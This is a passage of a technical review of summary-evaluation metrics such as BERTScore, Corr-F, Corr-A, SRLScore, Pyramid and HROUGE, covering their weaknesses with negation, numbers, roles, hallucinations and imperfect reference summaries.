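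Zhang and colleagues picked these extreme cases to show disagreement. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 translation metrics systematically, with about 1,000 examples of each of 35 changes to a translation, such as a negation, an antonym or a different name. A metric passes an example if it scores the original above the altered version. Metrics built on language models did far better than those that compare strings. BERTScore, for example, lowered the score when "relieve the pain" became "relieve the pleasure".

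But a metric can pass this test even if its score drops only slightly. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, used the same examples to measure how sensitive an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, was to each change. They then trained the model further on about 60,000 sentence pairs, most of which paired a sentence with its negation or a paraphrase, and measured it again.

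| Change to the translation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Different name | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Different number | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Before training, a negation had about a seventh of the effect of an unrelated sentence, and a changed number had almost none. Training on negations helped with negations and, to a lesser extent, with antonyms. It did not help with numbers, and the model became less sensitive to changed names. Each kind of error may need its own training examples.

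BERTScore can also rate an incorrect text above a correct one when the incorrect one's wording is closer to the reference. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used sets of three English texts: a machine translation with errors, a corrected version of it, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then used the corrected version, which shared most of its wording with the faulty one, as the reference. With this reference, BERTScore rated the independent translation above the faulty one only 44% to 50% of the time, except when the error was an untranslated word (73%). BLEU did worse in both set-ups.

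### Newer embedding models

BERT dates from 2018, and its successors include models built from much larger LLMs. Many of them produce one vector for a whole text, and developers train them to give similar texts similar vectors, but they still have trouble with negation. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave a sentence and its paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82, but the same sentence and its negation 0.94. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with a copy saying "may very well be available". The cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated.

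Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that such comparisons mix up meaning and wording. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, and paraphrase it by replacing nearly all the words. When Frias paired sentences this way, all nine embedding set-ups he tested appeared to work backwards, and in 13 of 18 tests every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. He then wrote reversals and paraphrases that kept equal amounts of the original wording. The AUC for telling them apart ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across set-ups. When both kept most of the wording, the best two models reached 0.79 to 0.90. These models do represent negation, but their cosine similarities mostly follow the wording.

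Frias's test set is small, with ten pairs in each condition and one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some embedding models separated negations from harmless changes to a sentence and others did not, which supports the general pattern. Unfortunately, summaries resemble the natural pairs more than the balanced ones, because a good abstractive summary rewords the source, while a bad one may copy it with one word wrong. Frias also found that the best cut-off between "same" and "different" moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how much wording the texts shared, so no fixed threshold works well for both kinds of pair.

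Embedding models have improved less at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from LLMs averaged 56% and older ones 51%. One model reached 74% on small decimals such as 0.8, but the average on four-digit numbers was exactly 50%. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the model has to recognize that 20 is more than 15.

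*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether closer quantities get closer vectors, with no reasoning required. For example, "2 meters" should be more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". Across 24 models, this held for 68% of comparisons, and for 75% with the best model. Similarity partly depended on shared digits. The two models examined most closely placed 2.5 meters nearer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. Newer and larger models were not clearly better, and all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the older ones, came third. Opitz and Michail also trained a simple model to predict distances from the vectors, in case the vectors contained information that cosine similarity missed, but this raised average accuracy only from 67% to 68%.

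The evidence on names is older and more limited, because newer studies mostly concern negation and numbers. The best available figures are still from Anschütz and colleagues, who found that changing a name had about an eighth of the effect of substituting an unrelated sentence.

### Finding hallucinations by similarity

If summaries with hallucinations were less similar to their sources than faithful ones, embeddings could detect the errors without a reference summary. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes this approach in translation, where low similarity between the source and the output is a sign that the output is detached from the source. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) uses embeddings in place of an entailment model to compare several answers that an LLM gives to one question, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of hallucination.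 It does not compare the answers with a source, and two answers that differ only in a number could appear to agree.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a hallucination detector that combined three scores: the embedding similarity of the text and its source, an entailment model's estimate, and the share of the text's words that have a similar word in the source. He set its threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful texts it flagged.

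| Test set | Origin of the hallucinations | Faithful texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Texts by six LLMs | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

A swapped answer is usually off topic, so similarity detects it, but errors by LLMs tend to stay on topic. Sinha read 30 hallucinations from HaluEval and classed 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible but wrong inferences. In the WikiBio sample, 73% were invented facts, such as awards, which were easier to detect. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because only about 19 of the 238 texts were faithful.

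Embedding similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, and so did a newer and larger embedding model from OpenAI. The entailment model did no better on its own, but a pair of entailment models wrongly flagged 57%. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Its false-alarm rate therefore isn't directly comparable with that of a detector set to catch 95%. Sinha estimated that embeddings set to catch 67% would still wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers.

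## How Corr-F and Corr-A are computed

Corr-F and Corr-A use embedding similarity to find the source facts that a summary is about, which is easier than catching errors, a task embedding similarity does poorly. Each metric gives the source facts two sets of content weights, one from the reference summary and one from the generated summary, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets. Corr-F weights whole facts, and Corr-A weights their arguments separately.

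The metrics compare both the generated summary and the reference with the source, rather than directly with each other. A summary can therefore use quite different words from the reference and still score well if it reflects the same source facts.

### Encoding the two texts together

Xu and colleagues first split the source and the summary into facts and build the fact tree for each sentence. They then join the two texts end to end, run the result through BERT, and take each token's vector from the last layer.

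Joining the texts lets self-attention carry information from each into the vectors of the other. This helps because summaries sometimes contain common-sense or additional knowledge that the document lacks. For example, if a summary called the Eastmere bridge "the crossing", attention to the article could move that word's vector closer to the vector for "bridge".

BERT encodes the source twice, once with the reference and once with the generated summary. The same source word therefore has slightly different vectors in the two runs, so some of the difference between the two lists of weights comes from the encoding rather than from what the summaries report. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. XSum articles average 431 words, many of which BERT splits into several tokens, so many articles must be too long to fit. Xu and colleagues do not specify what they did with the excess.

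The next step produces one vector for each leaf argument, meaning an argument that contains no other fact. It is the average of the vectors of the argument's content words:

E(a) = average of e(k) over all words k in a that are not stopwords,

where e(k) is the vector of word k.

Xu and colleagues do not name their stopword list, and their example does not quite fit the rule. It averages the vectors for "her" and "thanks" to represent "her thanks", although most English lists include "her". In the same sentence, "who" is a whole argument. If the list contains "who", that argument has no words left to average, and the program must either skip it or give it a default vector.

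### Weighting arguments

For Corr-A, the weight of a source argument is its average cosine similarity to all the arguments in the summary. If the summary has M leaf arguments s₁ to s_M, the weight of source argument a is

w(a) = (1/M) × Σⱼ cos(E(a), E(sⱼ)).

BERTScore, by contrast, keeps only the best match for each word. Averaging dilutes a good match with the poor ones. Suppose a summary has four arguments, and a source argument has a similarity of 0.95 to one of them and 0.35 to the others. Its weight is (0.95 + 3 × 0.35) / 4, or 0.50, while a source argument with a similarity of 0.35 to all four has a weight of 0.35. In a summary with twenty arguments, the same good match would produce a weight of only 0.38. Small differences would not matter by themselves, because Pearson's correlation ignores overall scale, but the similarities between unrelated words also vary. In a long summary, that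 variation can easily exceed the 0.03 that separates a matched argument from an unmatched one.

The average has another consequence. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, and an average of dot products with several vectors equals the dot product with their average. The formula above is therefore the same as

w(a) = u(a) · ū,

where u(a) is the source argument's vector scaled to length 1, and ū is the average of the summary's argument vectors after the same scaling. In other words, Corr-A reduces the whole summary to a single vector and compares each source argument with it. That vector contains no record of which arguments belonged to the same verb, or which of them was the doer.

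### Weighting facts

Corr-F compares whole facts, so it needs a similarity between a source fact F and a summary fact G. It takes every leaf argument of F with every leaf argument of G, including the leaves of any facts nested inside them, and averages the similarities of these pairs after two adjustments:

sim(F, G) = average over all pairs (a, s) of β(F, a) × β(G, s) × cos(E(a), E(s)), using only cosines above 0.6.

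The factor β reduces the influence of arguments deep in the tree. It is 1/√d, where d is the argument's distance from the fact. In the sentence about the Queen's tweet, "her thanks" is at distance 1 from the tweeting fact, so its β is 1. "People" belongs to the nested fact about sending messages, so it counts towards both facts. Its β is 1 for the sending fact, which is at distance 1, and 0.71 for the tweeting fact, which is at distance 2.

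The weight of a source fact is its average similarity to the K facts in the summary:

w(F) = (1/K) × Σⱼ sim(F, Gⱼ).

The formulas here use cosine similarity, although Xu and colleagues call the quantity "cosine distance". That term normally means 1 minus the cosine, which is close to 0 for nearly identical vectors. Their threshold is meant to discard pairs with a weak semantic relation, and it keeps pairs that score above 0.6. If the scores were distances, it would keep unrelated pairs and discard good matches. Xu and colleagues also treat a source fact as selected when its weight is above 0, which makes sense only for a similarity. The choice does not affect Corr-A, because replacing every cosine with 1 minus the cosine turns each weight w into 1 − w in both lists, which leaves their correlation unchanged.

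### A worked example

Take the Eastmere article again, with the reference "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for six months". The reference contains one fact, whose leaf arguments, without stopwords, are "Eastmere", "close", "harbour bridge" and "six months". Suppose only the following pairs have a similarity above 0.6 (the figures are invented).

| Source argument | Reference argument | Similarity |
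|---|---|---|
| Eastmere council | Eastmere | 0.85 |
| close | close | 0.95 |
| town's harbour bridge | harbour bridge | 0.95 |
| March | six months | 0.65 |
| six months | six months | 0.95 |

The article's first sentence contains a fact about the vote, and the fact about the closure is nested inside it. The vote fact has six leaf arguments: the council, "voted" and "Tuesday" at distance 1, and "close", the bridge and "March" at distance 2. The example counts the council once, although it is the doer of both verbs. Six source arguments and four reference arguments make 24 pairs, four of which pass the threshold. Their discounted sum is 0.85 + (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.65)/√2, or 2.65.

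The average depends on how the program treats the 20 pairs that failed the threshold. If they count as zero, the average is 2.65/24, or 0.11. If the program leaves them out, it is 2.65/4, or 0.66. Xu and colleagues' formula applies the threshold to each cosine before averaging, which suggests that a failed pair counts as zero, but they do not specify this. The weights of four of the article's facts show that the choice matters a great deal.

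| Source fact | Pairs above 0.6 | Weight if failed pairs count as zero | Weight if the average leaves them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | 4 of 24 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| The council will close the bridge from March | 4 of 16 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| The repairs will take six months | 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Drivers face a 12-mile detour | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 |

Counting failed pairs as zero ranks the closure first, as a reader would. Leaving them out ranks the repairs first, because the only pair that passed was nearly perfect and the failed pairs no longer lower the average. One shared phrase is then enough to give a source fact a high weight.

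If pairs that don't match count as zero, a fact's weight depends on how many arguments it has. Suppose the summary copies a source fact exactly, and each of the fact's *n* arguments matches only its own copy. Then *n* of the *n* × *n* pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest count as zero, so the weight is 1/n, which is 0.50 for a fact with two arguments and 0.20 for one with five. Source facts with few arguments will therefore tend to have higher weights whichever summary the program compares them with. This affects both lists in the same way, so it may raise the correlation between any two summaries of the same document, good or bad.

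In the same example, suppose the summary falsely says "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for two months", and "two months" has a similarity of 0.85 to "six months" and still 0.65 to "March". Only the weight of the repairs changes, falling from 0.08 to 0.07 if failed pairs count as zero. The correlation with the reference's weights over these four facts is then 0.999, or 0.994 if the average leaves failed pairs out. Both values are high because the score measures only whether the summary is about the same source facts as the reference.

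### Correlating the weights

Corr-F is the Pearson correlation, over all the facts in the source, between the weights from the generated summary and those from the reference. Corr-A is the same calculation over all the leaf arguments. Scaling a list of weights or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so only the pattern of the weights matters.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an article about an Australian runner who was badly burned in a bushfire and later completed the Hawaii Ironman, a triathlon. The reference gives fairly high weights to four facts in the article. The BertSumAbs summary reflects three and has a Corr-F of 0.96 and a Corr-A of 0.88. The TConvS2S summary reflects two and also gives high weights to facts that the reference ignores. It nonsensically describes a runner as both the first winner of a race and the first in nearly three decades, yet it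 has a Corr-F of 0.67 and a Corr-A of 0.73. A summary can apparently get a correlation of about 0.7 with little more than the right general topic, so scores should be compared with that level, not with 0.

Pearson's correlation is also undefined for some summaries. If every pair of arguments falls below the threshold, every source fact has a weight of 0, and the formula divides by zero because the weights don't vary. A summary unrelated to its source would therefore have no Corr-F unless the program sets a value for this case. Corr-A has no threshold, so it is unlikely to have this problem.

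### Additions and omissions

The calculations below use the formulas to derive how Corr-F responds to different kinds of error, without running the program. They ignore the small shifts in the vectors that occur when BERT encodes the source with a different summary.

Suppose a source contains four facts, and a reference with one fact gives these facts the weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. These weights are larger than most of those in the Eastmere example, but only the proportions between weights affect the correlation.

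| Generated summary | Weights of the four source facts | Corr-F |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact as the reference | 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 1.00 |
| A different source fact | 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | −0.27 |
| The reference's fact plus an unrelated invention | 0.4, 0.05, 0.15, 0 | 1.00 |
| The reference's fact plus a true detail from the third source fact | 0.45, 0.1, 0.5, 0 | 0.77 |

The second summary covers the wrong fact, and its score falls steeply. For the first source fact, the reference's weight is 0.5 above its average, while this summary's weight is 0.175 below its average. The second source fact has the opposite pattern. A summary like this could be entirely faithful and still miss the main point, and the lower score shows that the metric detects this kind of omission.

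The third summary contains a statement unrelated to the source. All of the statement's pairs fall below the threshold, so its similarity to every source fact is 0. Each source fact's weight is an average over the summary's two facts, so the unrelated statement halves every weight. Halving all the weights does not change their correlation with another list, so the score is still 1.00. Nine such statements would divide every weight by ten, and the score would still be 1.00. The program might instead ignore any summary fact that has no pairs above the threshold, in which case the weights would not change and the score would also be 1.00.

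The fourth summary adds a true detail whose similarities to the four source facts are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Averaging these with the reference's weights raises the third source fact's weight above the first's, and the score drops to 0.77. The summary is entirely faithful but scores lower than the one with the invented statement. A false statement on the same subject would lower the score about as much, since similarity depends mostly on the subject.

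Corr-F therefore penalises a change of emphasis, whether or not the added text is true. Dropping a fact also changes the emphasis. Suppose the reference has a second fact, with similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 to the source facts. The reference's weights become 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45. A generated summary that omits the second fact has the original weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so its Corr-F is only 0.26.

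Xu and colleagues wanted their metrics to be more sensitive to both hallucinations and omissions than word-based metrics are. The formulas support this for omissions, but for hallucinations the result depends on whether the invented content replaces something in the reference or is added to it. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so an invention usually replaces something in the reference, and the score falls because that content is missing. In a longer summary, a program can cover every fact in the reference and then add a false one, so there is no missing content to lower the score.

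In practice, adding an invented fact to a summary will usually lower Corr-F a little. Summaries mostly invent things on the topic of the source, so some pairs of invented and source facts will pass the threshold. Unrelated pairs may occasionally pass too, since some models give unrelated texts similarities of around 0.6. An invented fact that is equally similar to every source fact doesn't lower the score, because it adds the same constant to every weight. Corr-A behaves the same way, except that it has no threshold, so every invented argument adds some weight to every source argument, and the score falls only to the extent that these additions are uneven.

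### The word "not"

SRL programs label "not" as an argument of its verb, so it can be a leaf by itself. How the metrics treat it depends on the stopword list. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) points out that such lists have surprising gaps and entries. Some include "hasn't" but not "hadn't", for example, and some include "computer". Many lists contain "not". The one in scikit-learn, a popular Python toolkit, also contains number words such as "six" and "two".

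If the list contains "not", then "the council will close the bridge" and "the council will not close the bridge" have the same leaf arguments: the council, "close" and the bridge. Their scores can differ only because "not" changes BERT's vectors for the words around it. The same is true of "six months" and "two months" if the list contains number words, since both reduce to "months".

If the list leaves "not" in, the negated summary has one more argument, which probably has no close match in the source unless the source also contains a "not". If failed pairs count as zero, the extra pairs reduce every source fact's weight by the same proportion, so Corr-F does not change. If the average leaves failed pairs out, the weights stay the same. Corr-A also includes the similarity between "not" and each source argument, which affects the score only if "not" is closer to some arguments than to others.

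If the source contains a "not", the "not" in the summary would match it closely, wherever it occurs and whatever it negates. If the Eastmere article had ended with "buses will not run on Sundays", a summary saying that the council will not close the bridge would raise the weight of the fact about the buses. This would lower the score a little, for a reason unrelated to the bridge.

### Who did what to whom

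Corr-F and Corr-A use SRL labels only to find where each argument begins and ends. Both metrics then compare every source argument with every summary argument, whatever their roles. "Acme sued Borel" and "Borel sued Acme" have the same three leaves, so their weights would be the same if context had no effect.

Context does make some difference, because BERT's vector for a name depends on the rest of the sentence. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) tested this with sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". Probes, which are small classifiers used to predict a property from a model's vectors, gave clearly different results for the same word as subject and as object. According to *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023), BERT makes this distinction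 reliably only in its higher layers, which favours Corr-F and Corr-A because they use the last layer.

Older evidence is less favourable. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT uses both participants in an event to predict the verb, with sentences such as one about which customer a waitress had served. Replacing either noun with a vague word such as "one" or "other" barely changed the accuracy of the smaller of the two BERT models, which suggests that it relied mainly on one noun or the other.

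Even if the vectors record the roles, the score may hardly reflect them. A probe can learn to use only the part of the vector that carries the role, but a cosine uses every part, and most of a name's vector will be the same in both sentences. For example, suppose the source has three facts: Acme sued Borel, Borel denied the claim, and the court will meet in May. Let a name have a similarity of 0.95 to itself in the same role and 0.88 in the other role. Let "sued" have a similarity of 0.95 to itself and 0.65 to "claim", and let all other similarities be below 0.6. If failed pairs count as zero, the weights are as follows.

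| Summary | Acme sued Borel | Borel denied the claim | The court will meet in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "Acme sued Borel" | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Generated: "Borel sued Acme" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |

The correlation between these weights is 0.998. The swap slightly lowers the weight of the lawsuit and slightly raises the weight of the denial, because Borel is now the doer in both. Role would have to affect the vectors much more to make a visible difference to the score.

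The same weakness applies to arguments that move from one fact to another. If failed pairs count as zero and the summary's facts all have the same number of arguments at the same depth, the weight of a source fact depends only on the sum over all its pairs. Moving an argument to a different verb leaves that sum unchanged. The BertSumAbs summary in Xu and colleagues' example, which has a Corr-F of 0.96, contains such an error. In the reference, the runner completes the Hawaii Ironman, but in the summary the bushfire is in Hawaii and she completes "an ironman triathlon".

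In another example, the TConvS2S summary has the wrong doer. In the reference, France stands by its nomination of an openly gay ambassador to the Vatican, but in the summary the Vatican announces the appointment of a new ambassador to itself. In the BertSumAbs summary, France is considering whether to appoint an ambassador. The two summaries have similar Corr-F scores, 0.69 for TConvS2S and 0.73 for BertSumAbs, but their Corr-A scores differ more, at 0.39 and 0.59. Both summaries also leave out important facts, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the wrong doer.

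A metric can use the roles instead. SRLScore, from *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, compares agent with agent, verb with verb and so on through its seven slots. For each fact in the summary, it computes

S(summary fact, source fact) = Σ wᵢ × simᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run only over the slots that the summary fact fills, simᵢ is the similarity of the two entries in slot i, and wᵢ is the weight of the slot. Leaving out a date, for example, therefore costs nothing. SRLScore then takes the source fact with the highest S for each summary fact, and averages these values over the summary. It doesn't use a reference.

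The next table applies both metrics to short invented examples. SRLScore uses equal slot weights and exact matching, so identical entries count as 1 and all others as 0. For Corr-F, the examples assume that the reference repeats the source sentence shown, the source also contains unrelated facts, and "not" is a stopword. They ignore the effects of context.

| Source sentence | Generated summary | SRLScore | Corr-F |
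|---|---|---|---|
| Acme sued Borel. | Borel sued Acme. | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Acme sued Borel. | Acme sued Borel. Pigs flew. | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Acme will sue Borel. | Acme will not sue Borel. | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Acme will not sue Borel. | Acme will sue Borel. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Acme bought the firm from Borel. | Borel sold the firm to Acme. | 0.25 | about 1.00 |

SRLScore lowers the score for the swapped names and for the invention, because every fact in the summary needs its own match in the source. It has a slot for negation, so it also detects an added "not", but it doesn't detect a dropped one. The summary "Acme will sue Borel" leaves the negation slot empty, the formula skips empty slots, and everything else matches.

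The last row is a true paraphrase, and here ignoring roles helps. Buying and selling describe the same event with the doer and the other party exchanged, so a comparison by role matches only "the firm". Using word vectors instead of exact matching would give partial credit for "sold" and "bought", but Acme and Borel would still be in different roles. Corr-F matches each name with itself wherever it occurs, so it cannot distinguish this exchange, which keeps the meaning, from the one in the lawsuit, which reverses it.

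## Who decides which source facts matter

Corr-F compares two sets of content weights and treats the set from the reference as correct. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that a good summary reflects all the relevant facts, and that the relevant facts are the ones in the reference. On XSum, each reference is a single sentence by one journalist, so that journalist decides which facts in the article matter. Another competent writer might have picked different facts, and the journalist may have included facts that the article does not contain.

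### Counting references: the Pyramid method

The Pyramid method allows for such differences between writers. It weights each summary content unit by the number of references that contain it. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown observe in *The Pyramid Method* that two summaries can report different things and be equally good. Suppose four people each summarised the Eastmere article, and each included four units.

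| Unit | References that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| The closure starts in March | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| The repairs will take six months | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| A free ferry will run | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Engineers found cracks | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Drivers face a 12-mile detour | 4 | 1 |
| The council voted on Tuesday | 3 | 1 |

Annotators score a generated summary by marking its units, adding up their weights, and dividing by the highest total possible for that many units. A summary that reports the closure, the six months, the ferry and the detour totals 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The highest possible total for four units is 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so the score is 0.83. References 1 and 2 would both get 12 out of 12, although one mentions the cracks and the other the ferry.

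In the same example, a score based on a single reference depends heavily on which reference is used. If a program had written the fourth person's summary, the summary would score 0.75 against reference 1, 0.50 against reference 2 and 0.25 against reference 3, because it shares three, two and one of its four units with them respectively. With all three as references, its units have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These add up to 6 out of a best possible 10, so the summary scores 0.60.

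The Pyramid score gives an invented content unit a weight of 0, the same as a true detail that no reference mentions. The method is also labor-intensive, because experts have to mark up every new summary.

### Highlights in the source

*HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) uses readers' highlights of the source article instead of reference summaries. Ten crowd workers read each of 50 XSum articles and highlighted up to 30 words they considered important, slightly more than the length of a typical XSum summary. They could highlight anything from single words to whole passages. Experimenters can reuse these highlights for any number of summaries of the same article.

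The readers did not agree much. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.19 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 across articles. On average, the ten readers' highlights together covered 38% of an article. Hardy and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to real differences of opinion. In the article with the lowest agreement, the highlights were scattered throughout the text, and even the journalist's summary only announced the topic.

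Other crowd workers then rated summaries from 1 to 100 on whether they contained all the important information (recall) and whether they contained only important information (precision). Some workers saw the article with the highlights as a heat map, some saw the plain article, and some saw only the reference summary. The table shows the lead of TConvS2S over PtGen in each case.

| Judges compared the summary with | Lead in precision | Lead in recall |
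|---|---|---|
| The highlighted article | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| The plain article | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| The reference summary | 2.5 | −1.8 |

PtGen scored highest on recall when the reference was the standard. The sample is small, with three judges for each summary, but one example shows how a reference can mislead judges. The TConvS2S summary described a yellow "be aware" snow warning that the Met Office, the UK's weather service, had issued for parts of northern Scotland. Readers had highlighted several of these details in the article, but the reference left them out.

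Hardy and colleagues also built an automatic score from the highlights. HROUGE is ROUGE computed against the article, with each n-gram weighted by how many readers highlighted it. For N readers who may each highlight up to K words, the weight of one word in one place is

h(w) = (1/N) × Σ (number of words the reader highlighted / K),

where the sum runs over the readers who highlighted that word. A reader who used half the allowance therefore counts half. The weight β(g) of an n-gram g is the average of h over its words, averaged again over all the places where the n-gram occurs in the article.

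Suppose ten readers of the Eastmere article all used their full allowance. Eight highlighted "bridge" in the first sentence, and two highlighted it in the third. Its weight is (0.8 + 0.2)/2, or 0.50. If six readers highlighted "harbour", the pair "harbour bridge", which occurs only once, has a weight of (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 0.70. The scores are then

precision = Σ β(g) × shared(g) / Σ (count of g in the summary)

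recall = Σ β(g) × shared(g) / Σ β(g) × (count of g in the article),

where shared(g) is the number of times that g occurs in both texts. The denominator of precision has no weights, so words that nobody highlighted lower the score.

HROUGE depends on shared words, so it penalises summaries that rephrase the article. It gave the journalists' summaries lower precision than those of either system. Corr-F also weights the source, but it can recognise paraphrases because it compares embeddings. However, it takes its weights from a single reference instead of ten readers.

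### References that go beyond the source

The main objection to this comes from Maynez and colleagues. Their three annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries of 500 XSum articles, including both the journalists' own summaries and those from the four systems. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Two of the systems, TranS2S and BertS2S, share a design, but only BertS2S started from BERT's pretrained weights.

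| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' summaries contained unsupported content about as often as the systems' summaries, and extrinsic content more often than any of them. For example, the reference summary for the article about Zac Goldsmith dates the London election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. Even intrinsic cases can be harmless. An article might mention both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist would still write "President Obama".

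If a reference contains something that the source does not, a faithful summary cannot match it fully, and a program can get closer to it by guessing. About three-quarters of the references in this sample contain such additions. This helps to explain why BERTScore, which compares summaries with the reference, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.190 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. Its contextual embeddings gave it no advantage over ROUGE-1, which reached 0.197. An entailment model that compared each summary with the article instead reached 0.431.

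For each article, Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to choose the best-supported summary from the four systems. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some drop was likely because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S.

XSum is an extreme case because its references are the opening sentences of news stories, but other datasets have the same problem. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) checked 50 human-written chart descriptions and found that 20 contained information that was not in the chart. They also showed that models learn to add unsupported information from their training data. They inserted sentences invented by GPT-2, an early language model, into a clean dataset of chart descriptions.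 A model trained on the clean version made no unsupported additions in 50 descriptions, while one trained on the altered version made 27.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then used an entailment model to remove unsupported sentences from real training data. Generated descriptions with hallucinations fell from 18 to 4 out of 50. ROUGE-2 fell slightly, from 44.8 to 43.7, and BLEU rose slightly, from 33.9 to 34.2, so neither metric reflected the improvement.

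Content that the source does not support can still be true and useful. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true. Liu and colleagues found that people ranked human summaries above those of each of five recent LLMs in 66% to 90% of cases, and rated them higher on informativeness and faithfulness. In a set of summaries that explain science to general readers, the human ones scored below the LLMs' average when the checkers used only the source, but their scores recovered when the checkers could also use outside evidence. A reference can therefore be a good summary and still be an unfair standard for a program given only the source.

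### What weighting only the source facts can fix

Xu and colleagues reply that Corr-F depends less on the reference than BERTScore does because it also uses the source. Corr-F weights only source facts, so reference content with no counterpart in the source should count for little.

The formulas partly support this. Adding an unrelated statement to either the journalist's reference or the generated summary leaves Corr-F unchanged. If only the reference contains the statement, ROUGE and BERTScore would give the generated summary a lower score, because part of the reference would have no match.

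But journalists seldom add unrelated statements. In the earlier example, the reference gave four source facts the weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. Suppose the fourth fact is about a ferry, and the journalist adds that the ferry will run every ten minutes, which the article does not mention. If this addition has a similarity of 0.7 to the ferry fact and 0 to the others, the weights become 0.4, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, and the Corr-F of the summary without the ferry falls to 0.48. A program could recover the lost points by writing almost anything about the ferry, true or false. The reply therefore works for additions on new topics, but not for new details on topics that the source covers.

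Corr-F also depends on how much space the source gives to a topic. Xu and colleagues found that it tends to give a summary a low score when the source only briefly mentions the content that the summary shares with the reference. Summarizing one article, TConvS2S correctly reported a new academy for children with mental health problems, which the article mentions once. BertSumAbs wrote that the academy would train people with mental health problems, but got a higher Corr-F, 0.82 against 0.73.

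Hospital discharge summaries are a harder case than news. They record what happened during a patient's stay and what should happen next, which doctors often decide only at discharge. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had an LLM split the discharge summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and look for each fact in the patient's earlier notes. It found support for only 18.8% of them, so a program that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four-fifths of the facts in the reference summaries. In summaries that two other LLMs wrote from the same notes, 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts had support.

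Dua and colleagues therefore score facts supported by the notes separately from unsupported ones. For each kind, they average the match counts in the two directions and divide by the number of distinct facts in the two summaries combined. The LLMs scored 0.255 and 0.236 on supported facts but only 0.030 and 0.026 on unsupported ones. ROUGE-L followed the unsupported-fact score more closely, so it partly measured agreement on information the LLMs could not have known. Separating the facts also makes it possible to count the LLMs' avoidable omissions, which were 67% and 57% of the physicians' facts that appeared in the notes.

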